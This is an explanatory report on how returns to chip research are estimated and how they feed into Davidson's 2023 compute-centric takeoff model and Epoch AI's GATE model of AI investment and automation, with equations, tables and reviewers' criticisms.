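The best-known evidence on returns to research comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They added up research spending by 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment, weighting some of it by the share of each firm's patents that concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of college-educated men to estimate how many researchers the money could have hired. This research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, while the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years. Each doubling therefore took 18 times as much research by 2014 as in 1971. The version published in 2020 reports the same result.

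The same numbers give the return to research. In 43 years, density doubled about 21.5 times. An 18-fold rise in research effort is 4.2 doublings. Dividing the first by the second gives:

r = 21.5 / 4.2 ≈ 5.2

The 18-fold rise is in yearly effort, but cumulative research would have risen by the same factor if effort had long been growing steadily.

Bloom and colleagues express the result through a different parameter, β, which measures how quickly progress gets harder. With A for chip density and S for yearly research effort, their equation is

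(dA/dt)/A = αA^(−β) × S

where α is a constant. Solving it makes A proportional to R^(1/β) once R is large, so r equals 1/β. Their β for Moore's law is 0.2, which gives an r of 5, in line with Davidson's fit to hardware prices. A low β may look odd next to an 18-fold fall in research productivity. The explanation Bloom and colleagues give is that research on chips grew faster than in any other part of the economy, because demand for better chips was so strong. Progress in chips gets harder slowly per doubling of density, but there were a great many doublings.

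Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to treating exponential growth as the natural baseline. Chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so the latest doubling added far more transistors than the first and unsurprisingly took more people. The return to research is measured against the same baseline, since it counts every doubling of density as equal progress.

The value of r changes with whose research is counted and how the analyst converts dollars into researchers. The table applies the same division to the alternatives that Bloom and colleagues tried, including two other deflators from the *Online Appendix to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"* (2019).

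| Measure of research effort | Rise, 1971–2014 | Return to research (r) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18-fold | 5.2 |
| Each firm's spending weighted by its share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 7.2 |
| All spending by chip firms, with conglomerates given less weight | 26-fold | 4.6 |
| Intel alone | 347-fold | 2.5 |
| Researchers' wages grow one point a year faster | 12-fold | 6.0 |
| GDP per person in place of wages | 11-fold | 6.2 |

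The Intel figure mostly reflects the growth of a start-up. In 1971 Intel accounted for 0.4% of the industry's research, so its own record leaves out nearly all the work that early progress depended on. The other figures range from about 4.6 to 7.2.

The start date matters because the cumulative total has to include research done before it. With steady growth, the stock in 1971 would equal about 15 years of research at the 1971 level. If it equalled only five years, cumulative research rose about 52-fold by 2014 and r falls to 3.8. If it equalled 30 years, r rises to 6.6. Starting the comparison in 1991, with the same assumptions about the 1971 stock, narrows the range of r to 4.7–5.8, because by then the research done since 1971 outweighs the unmeasured research before it.

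Changing the measure of progress has a comparable effect. When Bloom and colleagues replace transistor density with the semiconductor industry's total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined), β rises to about 0.3 and r drops to about 3. Neither measure exactly matches what a takeoff model needs, which is the return measured in FLOP per dollar.

No choice of deflator corrects for research done in other fields. Bloom and colleagues point out that advances in materials science, for example, may improve chips without appearing in the chip industry's research budget. This strengthens their case that research productivity has fallen, since outside research would have made it look higher. But it also means that part of the r of 5 is due to other fields, so a surge in chip research alone might bring less progress than the historical figure implies.

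A sudden surge in researchers may also lead to duplicated work. Bloom and colleagues test this by using S^0.75 in place of S, so that twice as many researchers produce 1.7 times as many ideas in a given year. With steady growth, this doesn't change either of the numbers of doublings being divided, so r as computed here remains 5.2. But a sudden hundredfold increase in researchers would speed up progress only about 32-fold at first, compared with a hundredfold under the baseline equation.

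Chips are also the most favorable case that Bloom and colleagues studied. For the American economy as a whole, β is 3.4, which gives an r of about 0.3. For corn yields, β is between 4.5 and 7.2, which gives an r of about 0.14 to 0.22. In a machine economy that spends a constant share of its output on research, an r of 0.3 speeds up growth as much as a learning rate of about 18%, while an r of 5 corresponds to a learning rate of 97%. Applying the chip figure to steelworks and power stations would therefore greatly change a forecast, and the economy-wide evidence does not support doing so.

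### Whether output caused the fall

All the learning rates above rest on correlations that could arise even if extra output did not lower costs. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, cite a simulation in which costs depended only on time and random shocks, and buyers bought more as prices fell. The usual regression wrongly found an effect of experience on costs.

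Irwin and Klenow tried to guard against this by allowing costs to fall over time for reasons unrelated to output. In one version of their model, they also used exchange rates and computer production, which affect demand for memory chips, to help isolate the part of output that cost changes hadn't caused. They could account for a firm's research before it began making a chip, but had no data on its research afterwards. Lafond and colleagues (2017) leave open whether experience lowers costs, and accept that Wright's law can predict the effects of a policy only if experience does so.

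The Second World War offers a better test of whether experience lowers costs. Battlefield needs largely determined how many ships and planes the United States ordered, so low prices weren't the main reason for high output. Production also rose steeply and then fell, which makes it easier to separate the effect of experience from the effect of time. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer gathered 152 monthly series on labor productivity, figures on the overall cost decline of more than 500 military products, and indices of contract prices.

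One of their examples is a Ford armored car. Monthly production reached 400 in September 1943 and had collapsed by the following spring, yet the labor needed for each car kept falling. They take this as evidence that cumulative production matters more than the current rate. On its own, the example fits a time trend just as well, so they needed many products with different histories. An earlier study of a Boeing bomber plant had found that productivity stopped growing once production slowed, but they didn't find this pattern across their own data.

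They attribute about half of the decline in costs to experience and half to a time trend, with large differences between products. In the earlier example of a product with 40% yearly growth and a 20% learning rate, an even split would cut the true learning rate to about 11%, and the rest of the decline would continue over time regardless of output. If output then doubled every year for ten years, the cost would fall from 100 to 21, compared with 13 if experience explained the whole decline. If output quadrupled every year, the cost would fall to 7 instead of 2. The wartime split may overstate the role of experience, which grew unusually fast in those years, though wartime urgency could have sped up the time trend as well.

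Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer don't claim to know why experience lowers costs. Workers and managers may learn on the job, or firms may do more research when they expect to sell more. The difference matters for an industrial explosion because, if research is the cause, robots that build more robots will get cheaper at the historical rate only if research grows along with production.

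## Davidson's compute-centric takeoff model of 2023

In Davidson's model, the price of computing depends entirely on research, so making more chips does not in itself make them cheaper. The model extends Bio Anchors, in which FLOP per dollar follows a fixed time trend until it nears a maximum. Tying progress to research let Davidson ask how much faster chips would improve if companies and governments invested heavily in AI, and then if AI did much of the research itself.

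Davidson estimates the length of takeoff from what he calls the effective FLOP gap, the factor by which effective compute must grow to get from AI that can perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them. His best guess is 10,000, though he finds anything from 10 to 100,000,000 plausible. The length of takeoff is roughly the size of the gap divided by the speed at which the largest training run grows.

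Davidson expects that speed to rise once governments and big companies "wake up" to AI's economic potential, which he assumes will happen when AI could readily automate 6% of tasks. The table gives his central estimates for the period after this wake-up, excluding any help from AI.

| Quantity | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips worldwide | 22% | 3.2 years |
| Share of those chips in the largest training run | 75% | 11 months |
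| FLOP per dollar | About 25%, rising toward 88% | Nearly 3 years, falling toward 9 months |
| Efficiency of AI software | 31% | 2.2 years |

Davidson can add these growth rates together because they are continuous. (A continuous rate of 88% multiplies a quantity by 2.4 in a year.) The share of chips in the largest run soon stops growing, because one project can't use more than a fraction of the world's supply. He bases the 22% on the recent growth of the chipmaker TSMC, wartime munitions production and the two to five years it takes to build a chip factory.

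### The hardware equation

In the full text of the study, *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson uses the return to research, r, to link FLOP per dollar to cumulative research:

H = H₀ × (R/R₀)^r

H is FLOP per dollar, R is cumulative research input, and H₀ and R₀ are their starting values. The growth rate of H is therefore r times that of R. The equation does not include the number of chips made or the date.

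Economists usually write the same rule in terms of yearly progress:

dH/dt = k × I^λ × H^φ

Here, I is the research done in a given year and k is a constant. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects the next discovery, and λ is a penalty for doing research in parallel. R is the running total of I^λ, and solving the equation gives r = 1/(1 − φ). With an r of 5.2, φ is about 0.81, and each doubling of FLOP per dollar takes 14% more research than the one before.

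Davidson estimates r by dividing the growth of FLOP per dollar by the growth of cumulative research spending. For spending, he extends Bloom and colleagues' data on chip and equipment makers beyond 2015 and adjusts it for inflation, whereas they converted spending into a number of researchers. His long-run figures for FLOP per dollar come from Bio Anchors, and those for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, come from Epoch AI.

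| Period | Growth of FLOP per dollar | Growth of cumulative research | Return (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2018 | 53% | 7.9% | 6.7 |
| 1970–2008 | 61% | 8.5% | 7.1 |
| 2008–2018 | 23% | 5.4% | 4.3 |
| 2006–2022, GPUs only | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |

Davidson takes the GPU figure of 5.2 as his central estimate. The true value could be higher if returns go back to their long-run level, or lower if they are now worse than in 2008–2018. The evidence for this range is thin because the first three rows rest on FLOP per dollar in just three years (1970, 2008 and 2018). An unusually good or bad chip in one of those years would shift two of the three estimates.

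The result also depends on which research spending the model counts. Davidson includes all semiconductor research, about $80 billion in 2022. He notes that long-run progress in chips also relies on materials science and the rest of electronics, while short-run progress may depend more on the small amount spent designing chips specifically for AI, which was probably growing much faster. He concludes that the model may underestimate progress in the near term and overestimate it later.

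The model predicted that hardware progress would keep slowing in the 2020s until the wake-up, because growth in cumulative spending was slowing. Epoch AI later found that the performance per dollar of AI chips rose 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, which is evidence against a slowdown. The finding covers only AI chips, and one new generation accounts for most of the gain, so it isn't a clean test of r. It does fit Davidson's suspicion that a model based on all semiconductor research would miss fast progress in chips designed for AI.

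### From more research to cheaper computing

After the wake-up, Davidson expects spending on hardware research to grow by 17% a year, compared with about 4–5% before. He looked for cases where a field suddenly had all the money it could use. American defense research grew by 15% a year from 1950 to 1962, and space research by 36% a year from 1954 to 1966, though from a small base. More recently, research spending grew by 17% a year at ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, and by 19% at NVIDIA. He would be surprised by a figure below 8% or above 35%.

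If cumulative research grew by 17%, FLOP per dollar would grow by 5.2 × 17%, or 88%. But cumulative research responds slowly to new spending. The next table applies the equation to three cases, assuming spending had previously grown at a steady 5%.

| Research spending | FLOP per dollar after 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly spending keeps growing at 5% | 3.7 times today's | 13 times |
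| Yearly spending switches to 17% growth | 5.6 times | 79 times |
| Cumulative spending grows at 17% from the start | 83 times | 6,900 times |

Multiplying 5.2 by 17% and ignoring the lag would overestimate progress in the first five years about 15-fold. Davidson worries that his forecast is too slow, because spending might jump at the wake-up instead of just growing faster. If yearly spending doubled overnight, the growth rate of cumulative research would immediately rise from 5% to 10%, which otherwise takes about eight years.

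The model also assumes a delay between a new chip design and its commercial release, with a central estimate of one year. The slow case is two and a half years, roughly the time needed to build a new factory, and the fast case assumes no delay because existing production lines can make the improvements. After release, factories need months or years to make enough of the new chips to significantly affect the world's total computing power.

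Two ceilings limit the process. As FLOP per dollar approaches its physical limit, r falls toward zero, so further research yields less and less. The full report also caps spending at 3% of world output, or about $2.5 trillion a year, which leaves room for about 20 years of growth at 17%. The summary on Open Philanthropy's website gives a cap of 1% instead, which would leave about 15 years.

Davidson anticipated the objection that the current way of making chips is nearing its limits. He replied that his equation already makes each doubling harder than the last, and that the falling r makes it harder still. He added that a new way of building computers could bring faster progress than the current one. He had not studied the engineering in detail and acknowledged that doing so might show his forecast to be too optimistic.

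### Why 5.2 is not a learning rate

The cost of a computation falls 97% with each doubling of cumulative research, not of output. If cumulative research grows 5% a year, it doubles in 14 years, so the cost falls about 23% a year.

The return of 5.2 is so high because research spending has grown so slowly. Lafond and colleagues compared the fall in transistor costs with cumulative output that grew 79% a year, and got an exponent of 0.849. FLOP per dollar rose about as fast as transistor costs fell, but Davidson compared its rise with cumulative research that grew only 7.9% a year, and got 6.7.

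If a modeller mistook 5.2 for a Wright's law exponent and applied it to the number of chips made, growing at Davidson's 22%, the forecast would show FLOP per dollar tripling every year and rising about 300-fold in five years. The research equation gives a 5.6-fold rise with faster spending.

The two rules also give different results if chipmakers double their output but do no extra research. Under Wright's law chips would get cheaper, while in Davidson's equation FLOP per dollar would stay the same. Extra chips can lower costs in his model only indirectly, for example by running AI systems that do more hardware research.

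### AI labor in research

That indirect route makes progress accelerate. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, a technical guide to the simulation, sets out three production functions, one each for ordinary goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines human labor, capital and the effective compute used to run AI. Larger training runs produce AI that can do more of the tasks. This increases research and output, which pay for and enable still larger training runs.

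If AI automates half of all tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which doubles the human effort on each remaining task. AI can also do far more work on the automated tasks than people did. The gain depends on how much the remaining human tasks limit total output. Under Davidson's best guess about this bottleneck, automating half of all tasks raises economic output between twofold and eightfold. The same reasoning applies to research, where he estimates that output more than doubles.

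Laboratories and equipment set a further limit. Davidson guesses that an unlimited supply of AI workers, with no additional equipment, would raise economic output about sixfold and speed up hardware research about a hundredfold. Still, if yearly research input rose 100-fold from a level that had been adding 5% a year to cumulative research, the cumulative total would grow sixfold in the first year. With an r of 5.2 and no other limits, that would raise FLOP per dollar about 11,000-fold. Forecasts for the end of takeoff therefore depend on the ceiling, the adoption delay and the penalty for parallel research at least as much as on the exact value of r.

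Davidson reported how fast each quantity was growing in the years before full automation, using the median of many simulations.

| Years before full automation | Doubling time of FLOP per dollar | Of software efficiency | Of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.1 years | 2.9 years | 21.1 years |
| 5 | 2.7 years | 2.4 years | 8.4 years |
| 2 | 1.2 years | 1.2 years | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 0.3 years | 0.2 years | 0.7 years |

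Hardware progress hardly changes for the first five years of this period and then speeds up about ninefold. At a return of 5.2, a doubling time of 3.1 years requires cumulative research to grow by about 4% a year, and a doubling time of 0.3 years requires more than 50%. Human researchers alone could not produce the faster growth in Davidson's model, so nearly all of the late acceleration comes from AI. He thinks the world output figures are too high because the simulation omits the time businesses take to adopt new AI.

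### The 2023 forecasts

Davidson estimated the length of takeoff in steps. He first divided the best-guess gap by the growth that human investment alone would bring, which gave about eight years. Simulating that investment in more detail, with extra bottlenecks, raised the estimate to 12 years, and adding AI automation lowered it to five.

He then ran 10,000 simulations with randomly chosen inputs. The median takeoff lasted three years, with a tenth under 10 months and a tenth over 12 years. The median date for AI that could automate all cognitive work was 2043. These results relied on Bio Anchors' median estimate that such AI would need about 10^36 operations using 2020 algorithms. With a lower median of 10^31, the date became 2034 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

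The technical guide gives slightly different medians: 2045 and 3.6 years. The abstract on the website of the organization, now called Coefficient Giving, still gives three years. Davidson's own median in 2023 was also three years, but his range was wider than that of the simulations. He gave a 10% chance to a takeoff of less than four months and a 10% chance to one of more than 20 years.

### What moves the result

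Davidson tested which inputs mattered most by moving each from a conservative to an aggressive value while holding the others at their best guesses. The amount of computing needed for full automation had the largest effect on the length of takeoff, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the penalty for parallel research, and the return to software research. The next three were how easily AI could automate research, how much the remaining human tasks would slow it down, and how far extra thinking time could make up for a smaller training run. The return to hardware research was not among the top seven.

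Davidson's estimate for software is much less certain than his estimate for hardware. Dividing the growth in image recognition efficiency (52%) by the growth in research spending (20%) gives a return of about 2.5. He halved this to 1.25 because researchers get quicker feedback on an established benchmark than on a kind of AI that nobody has built. In the simulations he let the return range from 0.8 to 5, which includes values on both sides of 1, the threshold above which AI software research can accelerate without any new chips.

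A simple calculation with Davidson's growth rates, without AI automation, shows why hardware returns rank so low. With his central values, the gap takes 7.5 years to cross, close to his own figure of eight. The table gives the results of changing one input at a time.

| Input | Slow case | Years | Fast case | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return to hardware research | 4.3 | 8.0 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Growth of yearly hardware research | 8% | 8.4 | 35% | 6.0 |
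| Return to software research | 0.8 | 8.4 | 5 | 3.8 |
| Effective FLOP gap | 100 million | 15.3 | 10 | 1.5 |

The return to hardware research makes the least difference, and the growth of spending on that research matters more, but this is mainly because historical estimates of the hardware return are close together. Halving the hardware return to 2.6 would lengthen the crossing to 9.3 years, and doubling it to 10.4 would shorten the crossing to 5.6, while halving and doubling the software return gives 8.7 and 5.7. Hardware returns are therefore a major uncertainty for anyone who doubts that the past record of chips is a good guide to the future. In the full simulation, software has a further advantage because better algorithms can be used without waiting for a factory.

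Davidson calculated that a software return of 2.5 would bring full automation forward by about three years and shorten takeoff. A wider FLOP gap lengthens takeoff but can also bring full automation forward. If the computing needed for full automation stays the same, a wider gap means AI can do 20% of tasks with a smaller training run, so it starts helping with research sooner.

The penalty for parallel research, third on Davidson's list, applies to hardware as well as software. Because research spending grew fairly steadily, the historical data determine only the product of r and λ. A modeller who believes that doubling the research effort in a year brings only 1.4 times as much progress (a λ of 0.5) must raise r from 5.2 to 10.4 to match the same data. As in the similar test by Bloom and colleagues, both versions fit the past but predict different results from a sudden surge of researchers.

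### Criticisms and replies

The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* thought the work was close to the best this kind of analysis could do, but likened it to forecasting the Industrial Revolution in 1750. The reviewer didn't dispute the return of 5.2. One of the most serious criticisms was about how hardware and software combine.

Davidson multiplies the amount of computing by the efficiency of the algorithms, so a better algorithm gives the same proportional gain whether a training run is large or small. A reviewer pointed to a 2021 comparison of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM. To match a transformer, an LSTM needed computing power that rose as the 1.18th power of what the transformer used, so the transformer's advantage grew with scale. Going from the training runs of 2022 (about 10^24 operations) to 10^36 would make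 that advantage about 150 times larger than simple multiplication implies. If later advances followed the same pattern, cheaper chips would make each one more valuable, and the model would underestimate what hardware progress contributes. Davidson acknowledges that some new algorithms help large training runs more than small ones, but he kept the simple product.

The same reviewer objected that the model leaves out delays between developing an AI system and putting it to work. Runaway growth requires those delays to shrink toward zero, and the reviewer wanted Davidson either to argue that they would or to include them. Davidson accepts that the omission makes takeoff look too fast, but he expects only short delays in AI research and chip production, where there are no customers to win over and fewer regulations. Partly because of the omission, his personal forecast allows for takeoffs about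 30% longer than those in the simulations.

In an online exchange, a reader asked whether the one-year delay for new chips was too short, since a rapid expansion would need new factories for both chips and chipmaking machines. Davidson agreed that the delay could be longer and explained that his figure averaged over improvements that need new factories and ones that don't. He added that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

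The reviewer also thought it misleading to vary one input while holding the rest at their defaults, because the effect of one input can depend on another. The simple calculation above supports this. Raising the hardware return from 4.3 to 7.1 shortens the takeoff by about four months if the effective FLOP gap is 100, but by three years if the gap is 100 million. Hardware returns matter most in slow takeoffs, where chips have time to improve. The reviewer also suggested starting the model in 2012 to see how well it predicted the following decade.

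Reviewers disagreed about whether the forecasts were too early or too late. This reviewer thought there was a good chance that new algorithmic tricks would make takeoff faster and earlier. Kannegieter, in a separate review presented to Davidson, gave five arguments for later dates.

Davidson considers his model's treatment of investment a significant weakness. He assumes research spending grows by 17% after the wake-up, without checking whether companies would profit from spending that much. If AI companies captured little of the value they created, they might be unable to afford much larger training runs, and takeoff would be slower. Epoch AI's later model, *GATE*, keeps the link between hardware progress and research. Greenblatt, in *Comments from Ryan*, judged it better than its predecessors at modelling how earnings from AI automation pay for new chip factories.

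## Epoch AI's GATE model of investment and automation

In GATE, which Epoch AI released in March 2025, an imaginary planner chooses how much to spend on AI research each year, whereas Davidson fixed the growth rate of that spending in advance. The planner divides world output between consumption and four kinds of investment: computing hardware, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as buildings and machinery. The planner tries to maximize the value of consumption over time, discounting the future by 5% a year, and knows from the start how AI will develop.

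As in Davidson's model, computing in *GATE* gets cheaper only through research. The efficiency equations have no term for the date or for cumulative production, so the model has no learning from production. In the short run, making more chips makes them more expensive, because expanding production quickly adds a steep extra cost.

### From investment to output

Investment in hardware and research adds to the world's effective compute, which the planner splits between training AI systems and running them.

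The amount of compute used in training determines which tasks AI can do. At the start, AI can do 10% of them, and the largest training run has used 5 × 10^25 operations. The share begins to rise at about 10^30.5 operations, and each further tenfold increase adds roughly 15 percentage points until AI can do every task at 10^36.5, a figure taken from Bio Anchors. Letting a system compute for longer on each task can make up for a training run that is up to about 300 times too small.

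The remaining computing power runs "digital workers". One worker needs 10^15 operations a year on the easiest tasks and 10^24 on the hardest. At the starting price of computing, the hardware for a digital worker on the hardest tasks costs $1 million, before any extra cost of expanding quickly. If chips and software each became ten times as efficient, the hardware would cost $10,000.

In GATE, digital and human workers perform tasks, which combine with ordinary capital to produce output. The tasks complement each other, so those that only people can do limit how much automating the others raises output. With the default settings, if AI did 30% of tasks in unlimited quantity and people moved to the other 70%, the effective supply of labor would be 2.5 times as large as without AI. If AI did 70% of tasks, it would be 21 times as large. The extra output pays for more chips and more research.

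Only computing gets cheaper in GATE's loop of investment and automation. Epoch AI holds technology outside AI constant, so a dollar of ordinary investment never buys more machinery than it did at the start. GATE also has no robots, and its digital workers do physical jobs as easily as office work.

### The equations for hardware and software

Let H be hardware efficiency, the number of operations a year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform, and let I_H be yearly spending on hardware research. With S and I_S for software, the equations are:

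(dH/dt)/H = θ_H × H^(−φ_H) × I_H^(λ_H)

(dS/dt)/S = θ_S × S^(−φ_S) × I_S^(λ_S)

The left-hand sides are growth rates. The exponent λ measures how much extra spending in a given year speeds up progress, and φ measures how much harder progress gets as the technology improves. (This φ equals one minus the φ in the earlier equation for Davidson's model.) The constant θ sets the initial growth rate to match recent data. The return to research spending is λ/φ.

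In GATE, better software improves every existing chip at once, while better hardware improves only new chips. Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch AI, praised this distinction as realistic and knew of no earlier model that made it. The model's chips wear out at 30% a year, a rate based on failures in the Titan supercomputer, so the stock turns over within a few years.

| Setting | Default | Range | Basis |
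|---|---|---|---|
| Starting hardware efficiency | 10^18 operations a year per dollar | 10^17–10^19 | NVIDIA's H100 chip at about $40,000 |
| Starting growth of hardware efficiency | 27.5% a year | Doubling every 2–3 years | Recent price-performance |
| Starting hardware research | $100 billion a year | $10 billion–$1 trillion | Budgets of large chip firms |
| λ for hardware | 0.14 | 0.0625–1 | Research on a chess program |
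| φ for hardware | 0.0769 | 0.01–1 | Davidson's return of 5.2 |
| Maximum hardware efficiency | 10^23 operations a year per dollar | 10^21–10^25 | Energy needed per operation |
| Starting growth of software efficiency | 70% a year | Doubling every 8–24 months | Image and language benchmarks |
| Maximum software efficiency | 10,000 times the starting level | 50–10^8 times | Several rough arguments |

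Epoch AI extrapolated the $100 billion for research from the $17.5 billion Intel spent in 2022. It assumed that about 100 firms do significant hardware research, with the second-largest budget half of Intel's, the third-largest one third, and so on. That adds up to about $90 billion, which Epoch AI rounded up.

### What more research spending buys

With a λ of 0.14, doubling the speed of hardware progress takes 141 times as much research spending, or about $14 trillion a year. Epoch AI based this λ on a study of the chess program Stockfish that estimated λ at around 0.4 for the work of human researchers. It multiplied that estimate by 0.35 to allow for higher spending pushing up the price of research. Epoch AI chose Stockfish because the data were by far the best available, but Stockfish is software, and the study does not cover chip factories.

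The 2025 paper also uses inconsistent values of λ and φ for its hardware return. Epoch AI set φ by dividing a λ of 0.4 by Davidson's return of 5.2, then lowered λ to 0.14 without changing φ. The resulting return to spending is 0.14/0.0769, or about 1.8. Davidson had already measured the 5.2 in dollars, so it needed no further correction for prices. In the documentation for the public simulator, the return itself is a setting with a default of 5.2, which implies a φ of about 0.027. The same mismatch for software lowers the paper's return from an intended 1.25 to 0.44, which is below the threshold of 1.

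For hardware, the mismatch matters less than the choice of λ. The next table shows the equation's solutions for hardware efficiency after ten years, as a multiple of its starting level, at three constant levels of research spending. Every version of the equation starts from the same 27.5% growth at today's spending and includes the limit on hardware efficiency.

| Yearly hardware research | Paper (λ = 0.14, return 1.8) | Simulator documentation (λ = 0.14, return 5.2) | Top of the range for λ (λ = 1, return 5.2) |
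|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 10 | 11 | 8 |
| $1 trillion | 19 | 23 | 1,400 |
| $10 trillion | 41 | 56 | 80,000 |

With the default λ, GATE's research rule behaves much like a time trend. Computing gets about ten times cheaper in a decade if research spending stays flat, and a hundredfold increase in spending makes it only four or five times cheaper still. The last column is close to Davidson's equation without a penalty for parallel research, and the same increase in spending there takes chips most of the way to their physical limit. Both values of λ are within the range Epoch AI considers plausible.

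### The limit on hardware efficiency

Epoch AI multiplies the growth rate of hardware efficiency by the share of the distance to the limit that remains, measured in factors of ten:

(log H_max − log H) / (log H_max − log H₀)

The default limit is five orders of magnitude above the starting level, so growth is a fifth slower once chips are ten times better and two-fifths slower once they are a hundred times better, on top of the slowdown from φ. The limit slows growth from the first year, long before chips are near it.

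The limit is based on the cost of energy. Epoch AI takes an estimate that today's type of chip could at best perform 5 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, assumes that electricity falls to a tenth of its current price, and spreads the cost over ten years. The starting efficiency, however, is based on the H100's 10^15 16-bit operations per second, and Epoch AI's conversion puts the 16-bit maximum about 16 times lower than the 4-bit one. Using 16-bit numbers throughout would reduce the limit to about 10^22, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold improvement instead of a 100,000-fold one. This is still well inside the stated range. Epoch AI also warns that some other cost could limit progress before energy does.

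### Why rapid expansion is expensive

GATE's adjustment costs stand for shortages of factories, chipmaking machines and specialized materials. Let u be the chips added in a year as a fraction of the existing stock. The formula in *GATE* then gives the following average cost per chip:

average cost = list price × ((1 + a × u)^χ − 1) / (χ × a × u)

Here a is the adjustment timescale, with a default of two years and a range of one to four. The exponent χ sets how steeply costs climb, with a default of 4 and a range of 3 to 5. The timescale comes from a study of 635 chip factories, which took 1.6 to 2.2 years on average, depending on the region, to go from construction to production. Epoch AI uses the standard exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and made a judgment to set χ higher, reasoning that chip production must be harder to expand.

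| Chips added in a year, as a share of the stock | Average cost, as a multiple of list price | Cost of the last chip |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (replaces worn-out chips) | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| 100% | 10 | 27 |
| 200% | 39 | 125 |
| 300% | 100 | 343 |

If the planner goes from replacing worn-out chips to adding 100% of the stock every year, the average cost of a chip rises more than fourfold. At the default rate of progress, hardware takes about six years to improve enough to offset the increase. For a jump to 200%, it takes 12 or 13 years. A surge in production therefore makes computing more expensive at first, whereas under Wright's law it would make computing cheaper. The added cost depends on how fast the stock grows, not its size, so it disappears when growth slows, while the gains from research remain.

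Golub called the assumptions about adjustment costs controversial and asked Epoch AI to explain its choice of formula. Recent history gives some reason to doubt them. If the stock of computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, as quarterly sales of AI computing power have, GATE's defaults would put the average cost of a chip at 14 times its list price. Yet performance per dollar for AI chips rose quickly over the same period. GATE's list price is also what buyers paid for the H100 in the middle of this expansion, so the model may double-count some of the cost of expanding. The comparison is loose because chipmakers could increase AI chip production by moving factory capacity from other products, which they couldn't do forever.

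The documentation also contains an example that could mislead anyone setting these parameters by hand. For an investment equal to the whole existing stock, with an exponent of 2 and a timescale of one year, it puts the loss to adjustment costs at around 70%, but the formula gives 27%.

### Default growth paths

With GATE's default settings, as described in *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), world output grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year, a common definition of explosive growth, when AI has automated 50 to 70%. To achieve this growth, the planner invests $25 trillion in AI in 2025, nearly a quarter of world output. *GATE*'s launch announcement gives a slightly lower figure of 20%. It adds that investment in computing supply alone may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level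 at the time.

The planner spends this much before AI earns much because full automation would be so valuable. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI under full automation. Even a steep adjustment cost is worth paying if it brings full automation forward by a few years.

Potlogea and Ho compare this default run, GATE A, with a more cautious one, GATE B, which changes three settings:

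- An "R&D wedge" of 10 reduces the benefit that the planner expects from research, to represent companies that can't capture the full value of their discoveries.
- Investors see a 50% chance that AI can automate at most 30% of tasks and a 50% chance that it can automate all of them.
- Workers whose tasks AI takes over can't move to other tasks.

In GATE B, output still grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks, and growth still becomes explosive around full automation. With the first two changes alone, the planner's initial investment in AI falls from 24% of world output to about 15%.

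The wedge alone hardly changes the initial investment. Potlogea and Ho take this as a sign that uncaptured benefits can't fully explain why real investment is so much lower. But the wedge is a weak test. It divides research spending by ten inside the equation, which lowers the expected rate of progress by only 28% with a λ of 0.14. It also leaves investment in chips untouched.

Both runs keep the default hardware settings. In the launch announcement for *GATE*, Epoch AI reports that even with modest returns to hardware and software research, the world could build enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, but it doesn't give the values used or the resulting growth rates. Epoch AI lists hardware and software returns among the settings that matter most in its experience, along with the compute needed for full automation and the FLOP gap. In December 2026, the documentation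 still listed a full sensitivity analysis as future work. The published runs therefore don't show how much of the 23% growth depends on cheaper chips and how much on buying more of them.

### Caveats and criticism

Epoch AI doesn't treat these numbers as forecasts. Potlogea and Ho call the default path far too aggressive and consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They use GATE for broader conclusions, mainly that growth can accelerate well before full automation and that the world may be investing too little in AI. The numerical method can also fail to find the planner's best choice for some settings, and Epoch AI expects poor predictions close to and after full automation. Once automation is complete, the planner stops training new systems because in GATE they have nothing left to learn.

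GATE leaves out the robots that physical work would require, the time businesses take to adopt AI, and possible shortages of training data, all of which would slow growth. It also leaves out AI's contribution to research in every field other than AI, which would speed growth up. *GATE* cites work suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could also severely limit training runs beyond 10^28 to 10^31 operations. Full automation would take about 10^30 operations, within that range, even with software at its default maximum and the most help from longer computing time.

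Reviewers criticized GATE as both too fast and too slow. In the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, economists reacted to the 23% figure with disbelief. Greenblatt ran the simulator's 95th-percentile scenario and got a much less aggressive takeoff than his own median forecast. He also couldn't see how AI in the model would change how fast people build chip factories, and thought the model in effect ignored AI that works faster or better than humans.

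The equations largely support Greenblatt on factories. The adjustment timescale and exponent stay constant throughout a run, so expanding chip production is as hard with billions of digital workers as without them. A user can lower both settings, but only for the whole run, including the years before AI could help. The treatment of research has a similar limitation, since its input is money and AI contributes only by raising the output that pays for it. Epoch AI defends this as a simplification that avoids tracking human and AI researchers separately. It suggests adjusting λ to represent human bottlenecks, but a constant λ can't represent bottlenecks that disappear as AI takes over the work.

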